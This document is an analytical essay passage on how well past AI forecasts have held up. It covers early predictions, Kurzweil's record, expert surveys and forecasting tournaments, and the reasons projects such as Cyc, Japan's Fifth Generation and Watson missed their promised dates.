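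Forecasts do differ between groups of forecasters, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". People trying to build general AI were the most optimistic, perhaps because they know more about it, or because people who think it is a century away choose other careers.

### How confident the early forecasters were

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original sources and found that AI was hyped between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate the hype. For example, Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep the advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face.

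The most extreme quotation may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the same article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

Other early forecasts were as bold as people remember. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, but it took forty years for a computer to beat the champion. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems of science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved a similar forecast to 1994, give or take ten years.

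A survey from 1972 is better evidence of what the field believed than any of these quotations. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. It had not arrived by 2022, so the largest group was right. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in the collection he examined came from three sets of people, one of them a close-knit group of futurists. Because the forecasters read each other's work, the collection's 95 predictions are much weaker evidence than 95 independent ones would be.

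### Checking Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes 2009 and 2019 in enough detail to check his record as a forecaster. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the chapter on 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them from true to false. A second group did the same separately. For 2019 he used 105 statements and 34 volunteers, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

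| Predictions for | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Armstrong's volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009, second group | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil rated his own predictions much more generously. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he judged 89 of 108 predictions for 2009 "entirely correct" and another 13 essentially correct, a success rate of 94%.

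Part of the difference comes from how the two men counted. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list counts this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. A forecaster can raise his score this way by adding safe predictions to risky ones. He can also be right by accident, as when Kurzweil expected most teaching to be remote by 2019 and a pandemic briefly made it so in 2020.

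Still, 42% is respectable for detailed predictions ten years ahead, and the drop to 24% at twenty years is large. Kurzweil did worst on virtual reality. A reader of Armstrong's post observed in 2020 that many of the software predictions, such as live captions on glasses and translation apps, were coming true around then. Kurzweil gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him.

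### Answering questions from the web

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2016, of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The survey asked about 32 tasks, three of which directly concern this subject. Between 38 and 47 people answered each of those three questions.

| Kind of question | Example | Standard | Median wait | Date due |
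|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid | How many species of lizard live in Great Britain? | Answer any "easily Googleable" question better than an expert with internet access | 7.2 years | Summer 2023 |
| Open-ended | What does it mean if the lights dim when the microwave is on? | The same | 9.8 years | Spring 2026 |
| No definite answer | How safe is seeing a chiropractor? | Give "good answers" | 10 years | Summer 2026 |

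A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, so a public demonstration up to a year after the date in the last column would still fit the forecast.

Machines could probably answer the questions without definite answers first. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could write a sensible page about chiropractors or about why birth rates decline as countries grow richer. The survey didn't define "good", but by any ordinary meaning of the word, machines could do this about three years earlier than forecast.

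In December 2021 OpenAI reported that, on open-ended questions, people 56% of the time preferred the answers of WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, to those written by its human demonstrators, who weren't experts. By 2024 scientists usually preferred answers from the GPT-4o version of OpenScholar to those of other experts, on questions harder than the one about the microwave. If preferring an answer is a fair sign that it is better, machines reached this point one or two years earlier than forecast.

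The factoid question is the hardest to grade, although the experts expected it to be the easiest to satisfy. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o with web search got 90% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A person who answered a sample of them matched the official answers 94% of the time. Machines had therefore nearly caught up with a careful person less than a year after the forecast's latest date for a demonstration. But the survey question covers *any* easily googled question, and an expert with a search engine rarely gets those wrong. In mid-2025 some free assistants still named a dead pope as the current one. Newer systems are better, but nobody seems to have run the comparison with experts specified in the survey, so on a strict reading the forecast for 2023 was too early.

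The experts expected machines to master facts first and judgement last, but language models wrote good discussions before they could reliably get numbers right.

Later surveys add limited evidence. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that asked when milestones would be "achieved and made public" instead of when they would be feasible, so its dates aren't comparable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that repeated all 32 tasks with a much larger sample. Respondents expected six tasks to take more than ten years, and none of the three web questions was among them. But the team kept every old task whether or not they thought machines could already do it, and a two-year forecast is hard to interpret when the task may already have been done.

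Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, graded all 32 tasks in February 2023. He judged that ten had come true and that the experts had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.19, better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. But it was only slightly better than the 0.21 that someone who knew ten tasks would come true, but not which ones, could have scored by giving each a 31% chance.

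A better argument for the experts is that changing their forecasts made them worse. Multiplying or dividing every predicted wait by 1.5 raised the score to 0.26 or 0.27, and shuffling the dates among the tasks raised it to 0.31. So the experts had some idea of which tasks would come sooner, even if they got the three web questions in the wrong order. Levermore calls his verdicts somewhat subjective, and he counted only what laboratories had made public.

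In *Discussion of concrete near-to-middle term trends in AI*, an online forum thread from February 2015, one writer made the usefully specific prediction that within five to ten years a search engine could answer which papers criticise a given paper. This is cross-referencing, and by 2024 PaperQA2 was finding contradictions between biology papers, most of which experts confirmed. Another writer replied that assistants like Siri would stay "annoying and not very useful" for the same ten years. Apple postponed its new Siri in March 2025, a month after that period ended, so both predictions were more or less right.

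### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid for a forecasting contest on how well AI would do on several benchmarks by June 2022. Two of them were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
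| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The contestants underestimated progress on MATH, where they had expected scores to reach 50% only in 2025, but overestimated progress in recognising deliberately distorted images.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. On average, the experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. On this one question, the experts' Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95, where the worst possible score is 1.

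Events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen, so one surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting. But the institute also looked at MATH, MMLU and a reading test. Across all four questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Skill at forecasting elections and wars evidently didn't carry over to AI benchmarks, and knowing the subject helped.

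The 2016 researchers were even further off about mathematics. They expected machines to take 33.8 years, until about 2050, to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition for undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human scored 90.

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its current panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

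### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasts about what AI will do outside of tests have often erred the other way. The researcher Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata, collects public predictions every year and grades the old ones. Of eleven predictions about 2025, she marked one correct and one partly correct. In eight of the other nine, the forecaster had expected too much. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during the year. Another expected an agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of work. In the ninth, Taylor herself had underestimated what language models could do with a word puzzle.

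Taylor points out that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot, so her list doesn't represent the field. The only correct forecast on it came from a sceptic, Gary Marcus, who said no system would solve more than four of ten tasks he had helped to choose.

Some grades depend on how people interpreted the forecast. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Taylor marked this false, and readers argued about whether he meant lines of code, and whose code he meant. In October 2025 Amodei said the forecast had already come true within Anthropic. The company put Claude's share of its merged code at over 80% in May 2026, which is compatible with his claim but doesn't confirm it. Neither statement covers programmers at other companies.

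*AI 2027* forecast assistants well but overestimated how quickly test scores would rise. It predicted that agents would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, by the middle of 2025, but the best scored about 75% that August. In February 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated that measured progress had been roughly 65% as fast as forecast, while most of the events described were on schedule. At that pace, progress forecast to take three years would take about four and a half.

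Their most important forecast isn't due yet. In April 2025 they gave 2028 as a rough median for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Taylor's list also includes a later estimate from Lifland, whose median assumptions put a similar milestone in May 2031.

Predictions of fast progress can come true. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, wrote in 2025 that models would be able to work by themselves for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's measurements passed eight hours months before that, though only at a 50% success rate. Schrittwieser didn't say how reliable the work had to be.

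### The forecasts on the table

The forecasts below are ordered from fast to slow. Most come from the surveys and Taylor's list. Two are forecasts as of July 2026 from Metaculus, a website that combined the predictions of about 1,800 people on each question. "The panel" refers to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which answered in April and May 2026.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
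| Anthropic, 2025 | AI matches Nobel Prize winners' intellect in most disciplines and works through complex tasks for days or weeks | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Andrew Critch, AI researcher, 2025 | AI can replace people for less money in most jobs, weighted by power | 75% by end of 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster, 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week | Median 2028 |
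| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a short Turing test, a test of what pronouns refer to, a school mathematics exam and an old video game | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "General" AI: one system passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car and does very well on MMLU and programming problems | Median October 2032 |
| Ege Erdil, economics researcher, 2025 | AI can do all remote work | About 30% by 2035 |
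| AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI outdoes a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Median 2116 |

The panel's date of 2050 is the halfway point only if the milestone is reached before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The overall chance of reaching it by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the date with even odds is later than 2050.

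### Different events or different beliefs

The first and last rows differ by ninety years. To find out how much of that gap comes from definitions, one can ask the same people a different question or ask different people the same question.

| What changes | What stays the same | Gap in the median |
|---|---|---|
| "Every task" or "every occupation" | AI researchers, 2023 | 69 years |
| Asking for a year or asking for a probability | AI researchers and event, 2023 | 17 years |
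| "Weakly general" or "general" | Metaculus, 2026 | 4 years |
| Respondents educated in Asia or in North America | "Every task", 2016 | 44 years |
| Surveying in 2022 or in 2023 | "Every task" | 13 years |
| Experts or superforecasters | The panel's question, 2026 | 3 years |

The largest gap comes from wording. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and forecasts for the two should nearly match. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain why they don't, but suggest that people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation", or thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question asked only when full automation would be possible. The occupation question also came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about a real surgeon may make full automation seem further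 off.

The second row is stranger still, because both figures are for the same event. Researchers asked for the year by which "every task" would have a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by fixed dates put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so the survey averages them, and its headline date of 2047 depends on that averaging.

Forecasts also depend heavily on beliefs about progress. Everyone surveyed in 2016 read the same definition, so it can't explain the 44-year gap between Asian and North American respondents. The gap had shrunk by 2023, when respondents educated in Asia expected the event 11 years before the rest. The median forecast moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

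Differences in definition don't explain why the slowest forecasts disagree. The panel's date is three years later than the 2023 researchers' date for "every task", even before allowing for the experts who doubt the panel's event will happen this century. It should be earlier, because the panel's event excludes physical work, while "every task" includes plumbing and surgery. The panel must either be more pessimistic than the 2023 researchers or have reacted differently to how the question was framed.

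Among the fast forecasts, the definition of the event matters more. Metaculus's "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass the pronoun test, which language models had passed by 2019, and to finish a video game from 1984. A company could have an excellent machine for searching its contracts while the question stayed open because no such system had finished the game. The 2023 survey's "every task" includes installing the wiring in a new house, which respondents separately put 17 years away. For anyone who accepts these dates, 2047 is therefore a latest date for machines that reason over a library, and they may arrive much earlier.

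The task in Patel's tax return forecast is the closest to the work a knowledge machine does. By his definition, the AI has to track down receipts on different websites, notice what is missing, email people for the invoices and fill in the form. This requires it to retrieve and cross-reference information, and to recognise that a document it can't find should exist. Anyone with a small business and an accountant can check whether the forecast has come true.

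## Why predictions miss, early and late

Most of the forecasts in the surveys aren't due yet. The older promises are past their deadlines, and the people who made them left enough evidence to work out what went wrong.

| Promise | Due | What existed then | What fell short | Test performance | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licklider's library | 2000, as a planning target | Web search, citation indexes | Cross-referencing, inference | About 2025 | About 2025 |
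| Japan's Fifth Generation | 1992 | Very fast inference machines | Cross-referencing | Speed target only | Never |
| Cyc learns by reading | About 1995 | About 1 million hand-written assertions | Cross-referencing | Never | Never, though people used hand-filled versions from about 2007 |
| Semantic Web agents | "Near future" (2001) | No date to check | Cross-referencing | No test | Never in the planned form |
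| Watson advises on cancer | First products by February 2013 | Products on sale, with little testing | Cross-referencing, inference | Agreement with specialists only | Some hospitals by 2018 |
| Apple's Knowledge Navigator | "Early in the twenty-first century" | Siri (2011), for secretarial tasks | Retrieval, cross-referencing | About 2025 | Research tasks about 2025, personal data in 2026 |
| Apple's new Siri | June 2025 | The old Siri | Cross-referencing | No public benchmark | September 2026, as a beta |

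The table has no column for whether people could rely on a system without checking it, because none of these systems was reliable enough. All of them fell short at cross-referencing. The Fifth Generation machines and Cyc could draw conclusions from clean statements, but only after a person had noticed that two statements were about the same thing.

### Vague targets and first steps

A vague target mostly makes a miss harder to see, rather than causing it. Nobody can name the year in which the Semantic Web's agents became late, because "the near future" has no end date. Cyc missed even though its 1985 plan had a deadline and a way of measuring each of its eight goals.

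The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, blamed missed predictions on the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that a continuous path leads to AI, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

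IBM, for example, called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems", but it got stuck on the next step, cancer care. In another of Mitchell's examples, somebody called the language model GPT-3 a "step toward general intelligence" after OpenAI released it in 2020. Whether it was is still open, but it was certainly a step towards machines that search and cross-reference, because today's research agents run on its successors.

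It's hard to predict from an impressive first result whether an approach will succeed at the next task. It is more useful to check whether what made the last task work is also available for the next one. Watson's engineers relied on thousands of old Jeopardy! clues with known answers, and cancer care had nothing like them. GPT-3's developers relied on more text and computing power, and they could get more of both.

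### The wrong component, the wrong method and the chosen example

Japan's Fifth Generation project improved one part of the machine while another part was the obstacle. Suppose that 90% of the work of answering a question is getting the knowledge into the machine and 10% is inference (an invented split). If inference becomes *k* times as fast, the whole job takes

0.9 + 0.1/k

of the time it took before. Making inference 1,500 times as fast, roughly what the project achieved, cuts the total by just under 10%, and an infinitely fast machine would barely do better.

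Lenat's prediction missed even though he recognised in 1984 that getting knowledge into the machine was the obstacle and worked on it for almost forty years.

Both projects also committed to logic. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two schools of AI dating from the 1950s, one that used logic and one that used statistics and took the brain as its model. Language models come from the second school, so in hindsight Lenat and the Japanese planners chose the wrong one. But Watson combined dozens of methods, and its cancer advice also disappointed.

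Choosing neural networks in the early 1980s wouldn't have saved either project. Researchers had studied them since the 1950s but lacked the data and computing power to train large ones, as Forbus points out in *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*. He concludes that an idea can take decades to mature and then take off only when conditions suit it. A project can survive starting with the wrong method if it can switch later, but the Japanese project could hardly switch because it had built its method into the hardware.

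Demonstrations on chosen examples also mislead. When Cyc found the photograph of "someone relaxing", the audience learned only that it could handle that question. When Apple's employee asked about her mother's flight, they learned only that the machine was supposed to handle it. The names people give to programs add to the confusion. Mitchell quotes a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a routine UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands, whereas if he named it G0034, he would have to convince people that it does. An IBM executive later used another wishful mnemonic in claiming that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds.

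Hand-picked examples can't explain what happened to Watson, though, because IBM had tested it on more than 2,000 clues it had not seen before. The test was fair, but it measured only how well Watson answered quiz clues.

### The planning fallacy

Even people who know exactly what they have to do tend to finish late. Psychologists call it the planning fallacy when people confidently expect their own project to go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects ran late.

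Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses to predict when they would hand them in. They also asked for a date if everything went as well as possible, and another if everything went as badly as possible.

| Assumption | Average prediction | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 34 days | 30% |
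| Everything goes well | 27 days | 11% |
| Everything goes badly | 49 days | 49% |

The students took 56 days on average, a week longer than their worst-case predictions. The real delay was longer, because the averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Still, students who predicted a later date usually did finish later, with a correlation of 0.77, so a supervisor could have got decent estimates by adding about two thirds to each predicted time.

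When Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task, the students mostly described how they would do the work and seldom mentioned how long such work had taken them before. They attributed earlier delays to one-off causes. The optimistic bias disappeared when the researchers made students connect their past experience to the new prediction. People who predicted someone else's finishing time overestimated it. Sceptics of other people's machines may likewise overestimate how long those machines will take to build.

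*Self-regulation of time*, a later paper on students' estimates, notes that researchers disagree about whether people usually underestimate or overestimate how long tasks take. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* raises the possibility that people misremember how long earlier tasks took, rather than being optimistic about the future. If so, a written record of past projects would help more than a warning about optimism.

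Experience doesn't remove the problem. Katt, Tawfik and colleagues (2021), in *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room*, had nine surgeons estimate times for 759 operations. On average, the surgeons were about right about how long they would operate, but they misjudged the work around their own part and underestimated the total time in the room by 17%. MD Anderson's Watson project had a similar problem when the hospital changed its medical records software. Groups are worse than individuals at estimating time, according to Jarrett (2005), in *Is your time always running out?*, which is a concern for a large project.

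The planning fallacy fits Apple's new Siri well, although Apple's overrun was proportionally larger than the students'. Apple allowed itself a year and took 27 months. The fallacy doesn't fit IBM, which had its first Watson products on sale within the two years it had forecast. It doesn't fit Cyc either, because the delay was too long. The students knew that other people had finished theses, but nobody knew whether a machine with a million assertions would start to read.

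### Incentives to promise

Some optimism is deliberate. Buehler and colleagues mention that backers of public works may give low estimates to win political approval. The Sydney Opera House opened ten years late and cost $102 million instead of $7 million, even though the building was smaller than originally planned. Outsiders can't tell from such figures alone whether the planners misled the public or believed their own estimates.

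Lenat's recollection that he started Cyc with little hope of success comes closest to settling whether the public forecast for a knowledge machine matched its builder's private opinion. If he remembered correctly, Cyc's public plan was more hopeful than he was.

The researchers who answered the 2016 survey weren't promoting a project, but some of the dates they predicted were also badly wrong, mostly by being too late. Incentives can explain why a company's promises tend to err in one direction, but not why disinterested people err in both.

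### Slow adoption by organisations

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that forecasters confuse what a machine can do with what people will do with it. They divide the path from invention to widespread use into four stages. Narayanan illustrates these with programming in *AI as Normal Technology*. Somebody invents a method (language models), somebody turns it into a product (an editor that writes code), early users learn to work with it, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. In a hospital, the last stage might mean deciding who signs off on a machine's advice and who pays when it is wrong.

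A better model speeds up only the early part of this process. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that their forecast of gradual change would hold even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although everyone can see the harm the delay causes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also insist that "deployment is not diffusion". OpenAI can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature overnight, but almost a year after it released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. They also report that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Adoption sped up in this case because a product change removed the need to pick a model from a menu, but it will take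 longer in air traffic control.

The sharpest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It argues that they looked only at the most careful adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. Their example was a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. A hospital buys such a tool after months of meetings, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT, and the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it in clinical decisions.

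Narayanan and Kapoor cite a much lower figure from a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, in which about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Clinical decisions include more than diagnosis, but that difference probably doesn't explain such a large gap, so the two surveys must also have reached different doctors or asked about different amounts of use. Neither figure measures how often doctors acted on an answer without checking it.

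Better data exist for American firms. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used a Census Bureau survey to examine the 18% of firms that had adopted AI by the winter of 2025–26. More than half of those firms used it in three or fewer business functions, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But in 23% of firms, workers used AI for their own tasks, sometimes when the firm had not adopted it, and this is the kind of bypass the reply describes. Workers mostly used it for writing, analysing documents and searching for information, so the bypass happens in knowledge work.

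Nomura and Tatsumi (2026), in *AI Deployment and Productivity*, also place the bottleneck in organisations, which lack the skills to build AI into their systems. Tatsumi works for Accenture, a consulting firm that sells help with this. *AI is not normal technology* is stronger evidence, because it argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI will change human life, yet accepts that adoption is slow where safety matters.

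The two sides also disagree about why safety slows things down. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because developers could test each improvement only as widely as was safe. AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in months, so a machine that learned as efficiently as a person wouldn't need decades. That reply doesn't address the time it takes to prove that a machine is reliable. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% sure that a machine gets fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers wrong. The machine would have to get about 30,000 checked answers right in a row, because 0.9999 to the power of 30,000 is about 0.05. At five minutes an answer, a pharmacist would need 2,500 hours to check them, however quickly the machine learned. The hospital could accept less proof, as it does with new pharmacists.

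Of the older cases, MD Anderson's project supports the argument about slow adoption, because its system was no use until someone connected it to the new records software. Watson for Oncology counts against the argument, because hospitals adopted it before any study had shown that it helped patients. The Fifth Generation project isn't evidence either way, because it never had a product to adopt.

### When forecasters were too pessimistic

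Bar-Hillel, who named the first-step fallacy, made the opposite error himself about machine translation. His best-known example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. Translating "pen" correctly requires knowing that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Colleagues kept asking why nobody gave the machine this knowledge. Bar-Hillel (1960) answered that this would require a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical" and hardly worth discussing.

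Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and was "quite certain" that translation by machine alone would never approach the quality of a qualified human translator, even for scientific texts. Language models have since made that prediction look very rash, and they correctly interpret "pen" in his example, "The box was in the pen."

He was judging by the method he knew, in which people would have to write out the encyclopedia for the machine. He was close to right about that method, because Cyc's staff spent 2,000 person-years writing one and didn't finish. He had also noted the view that translation research was at an impasse and needed a radical change of approach. The field later turned to statistics, but *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the survey containing his argument about the pen, has a section criticising the "Overestimation of Statistics".

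Dreyfus made a similar mistake. According to Papert's hostile account, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Dreyfus argued that a computer-controlled mechanical arm couldn't move fast enough to play ping-pong. In the 1980s, engineers built robots that played it.

Forecasters who allow for better hardware can still miss a rise in spending. If computers double in power every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much computing after ten years. If the budget also grows a hundredfold, it buys 3,200 times as much, which would have taken 23 years at the old budget. In 2012, the neural network that started the current boom was trained on two graphics cards made for video games. In 2023, Sam Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. A 2012 forecast based only on the speed of graphics cards would have missed that growth in spending.

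A forecaster can't know which new method will work, but she can include the chance that someone finds one. Suppose she gives today's methods a 2% chance of succeeding within twenty years. She also thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody finds a better method in that time, and that it would then have a 50% chance of succeeding by the same deadline. Her forecast should be 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 16%, eight times the figure for today's methods alone. This adjustment is easy to overdo, since someone who already believes the goal is near can always imagine another breakthrough.

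### Test scores and dependable products

In recent years, forecasters seem to have underestimated progress on tests and overestimated progress on dependable products. The mathematics results are an example of the first error. Apple's new Siri, Zuckerberg's prediction about mid-level engineers and the self-driving cars that Mitchell describes are examples of the second. In 2016 *Business Insider* expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million within a year. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but in far smaller numbers.

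A plausible reason for the split is that a test score rises whenever a model gets more questions right, but a product becomes dependable only when the rare, bad failures stop. Developers find those failures harder to measure and to train away.

Some exceptions support the hypothesis. Steinhardt's contestants were too optimistic about a test of recognizing deliberately distorted images, which measures something close to dependability. The researchers of 2016 predicted too early a date for answering easily googled questions, at least on a strict reading of the survey, whose wording left no room for occasional mistakes. Other exceptions count against the hypothesis. *AI 2027* predicted a higher score on software repairs than agents achieved, and it correctly predicted how few people would use assistants.

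The bigger weakness is that different people made the two kinds of forecast. Most of the forecasts that were too slow come from surveys and tournaments, and most of those that were too fast come from company heads and enthusiasts. Perhaps executives are simply optimistic about everything. Separating the two explanations requires people who made both kinds of forecast. The 2016 researchers did, and their forecasts fit the hypothesis, but on only a few questions. Daniel Kokotajlo also did, in a 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" and say he conceded that the ones about its social effects were mostly wrong. That suggests products and people are harder to forecast than technology, but not that forecasts about them are always too fast.

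The hypothesis would be doubtful if one group of forecasters predicted both a test score and a measure of unchecked use for 2028, and the score then fell below their forecast or the unchecked use came earlier than they predicted. The test must leave room for scores to rise. BrowseComp would be unsuitable because agents already score above 90%, so a forecast of 95% could hardly turn out to be much too low.

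### What success rate do the cases imply?

The Project Management Institute's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes how project managers counter the fallacy. They collect similar past projects, look at how those turned out and compare the new project with them.

Five of the seven promises in the table had a date, if Licklider's planning target counts as one. None of the five machines worked as described by its promised date. One promise came true if it is enough that IBM had something to sell. A rule for estimating a rate from very few cases, which goes back to the mathematician Laplace, is to add one to the successes and two to the total. That gives a success rate of 1/7 (14%) on the strict count and 2/7 (29%) on the lenient one.

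Neither number is reliable. Even if such promises came true 45% of the time, all five would fail about one time in twenty (0.55 to the power of 5 is 0.05). The cases also aren't independent. Cyc and the Fifth Generation project began within three years of each other, used the same kind of method and both lacked sufficient computing power.

The record also favours memorable failures. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that people tend to state beliefs they think others don't share. Someone who expects nothing for a century has little to announce, and nobody would quote her prediction sixty years later. AI Impacts puts the effect on median dates at less than ten years. Who becomes an expert matters more. In the predictions Armstrong and Sotala analysed, the typical person working on general AI was about two decades more optimistic than other AI researchers,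 according to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. People also forget forecasts that came true. Few know that MEDLINE arrived when Licklider had expected something like it.

So the famous cases make predictions in general look worse than they were. They may still be a fair guide to the next bold promise from a company or a ministry, because that promise will become famous for the same reasons.

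A better reason to distrust the 14% is that the starting point has moved. In 1982 and 1984 the builders had no machine that could read an ordinary page. In 2026 research agents retrieve, cross-reference and infer for paying customers, but not reliably. The old cases are evidence of how long it takes to build a machine that can attempt the work at all. Self-driving cars are a closer precedent for making such a machine reliable, because their developers could show impressive drives many years before anyone could safely sleep in the back seat. The comparison is imperfect because a reader who doubts a report has time to check the source, whereas a car has to be right within a second.
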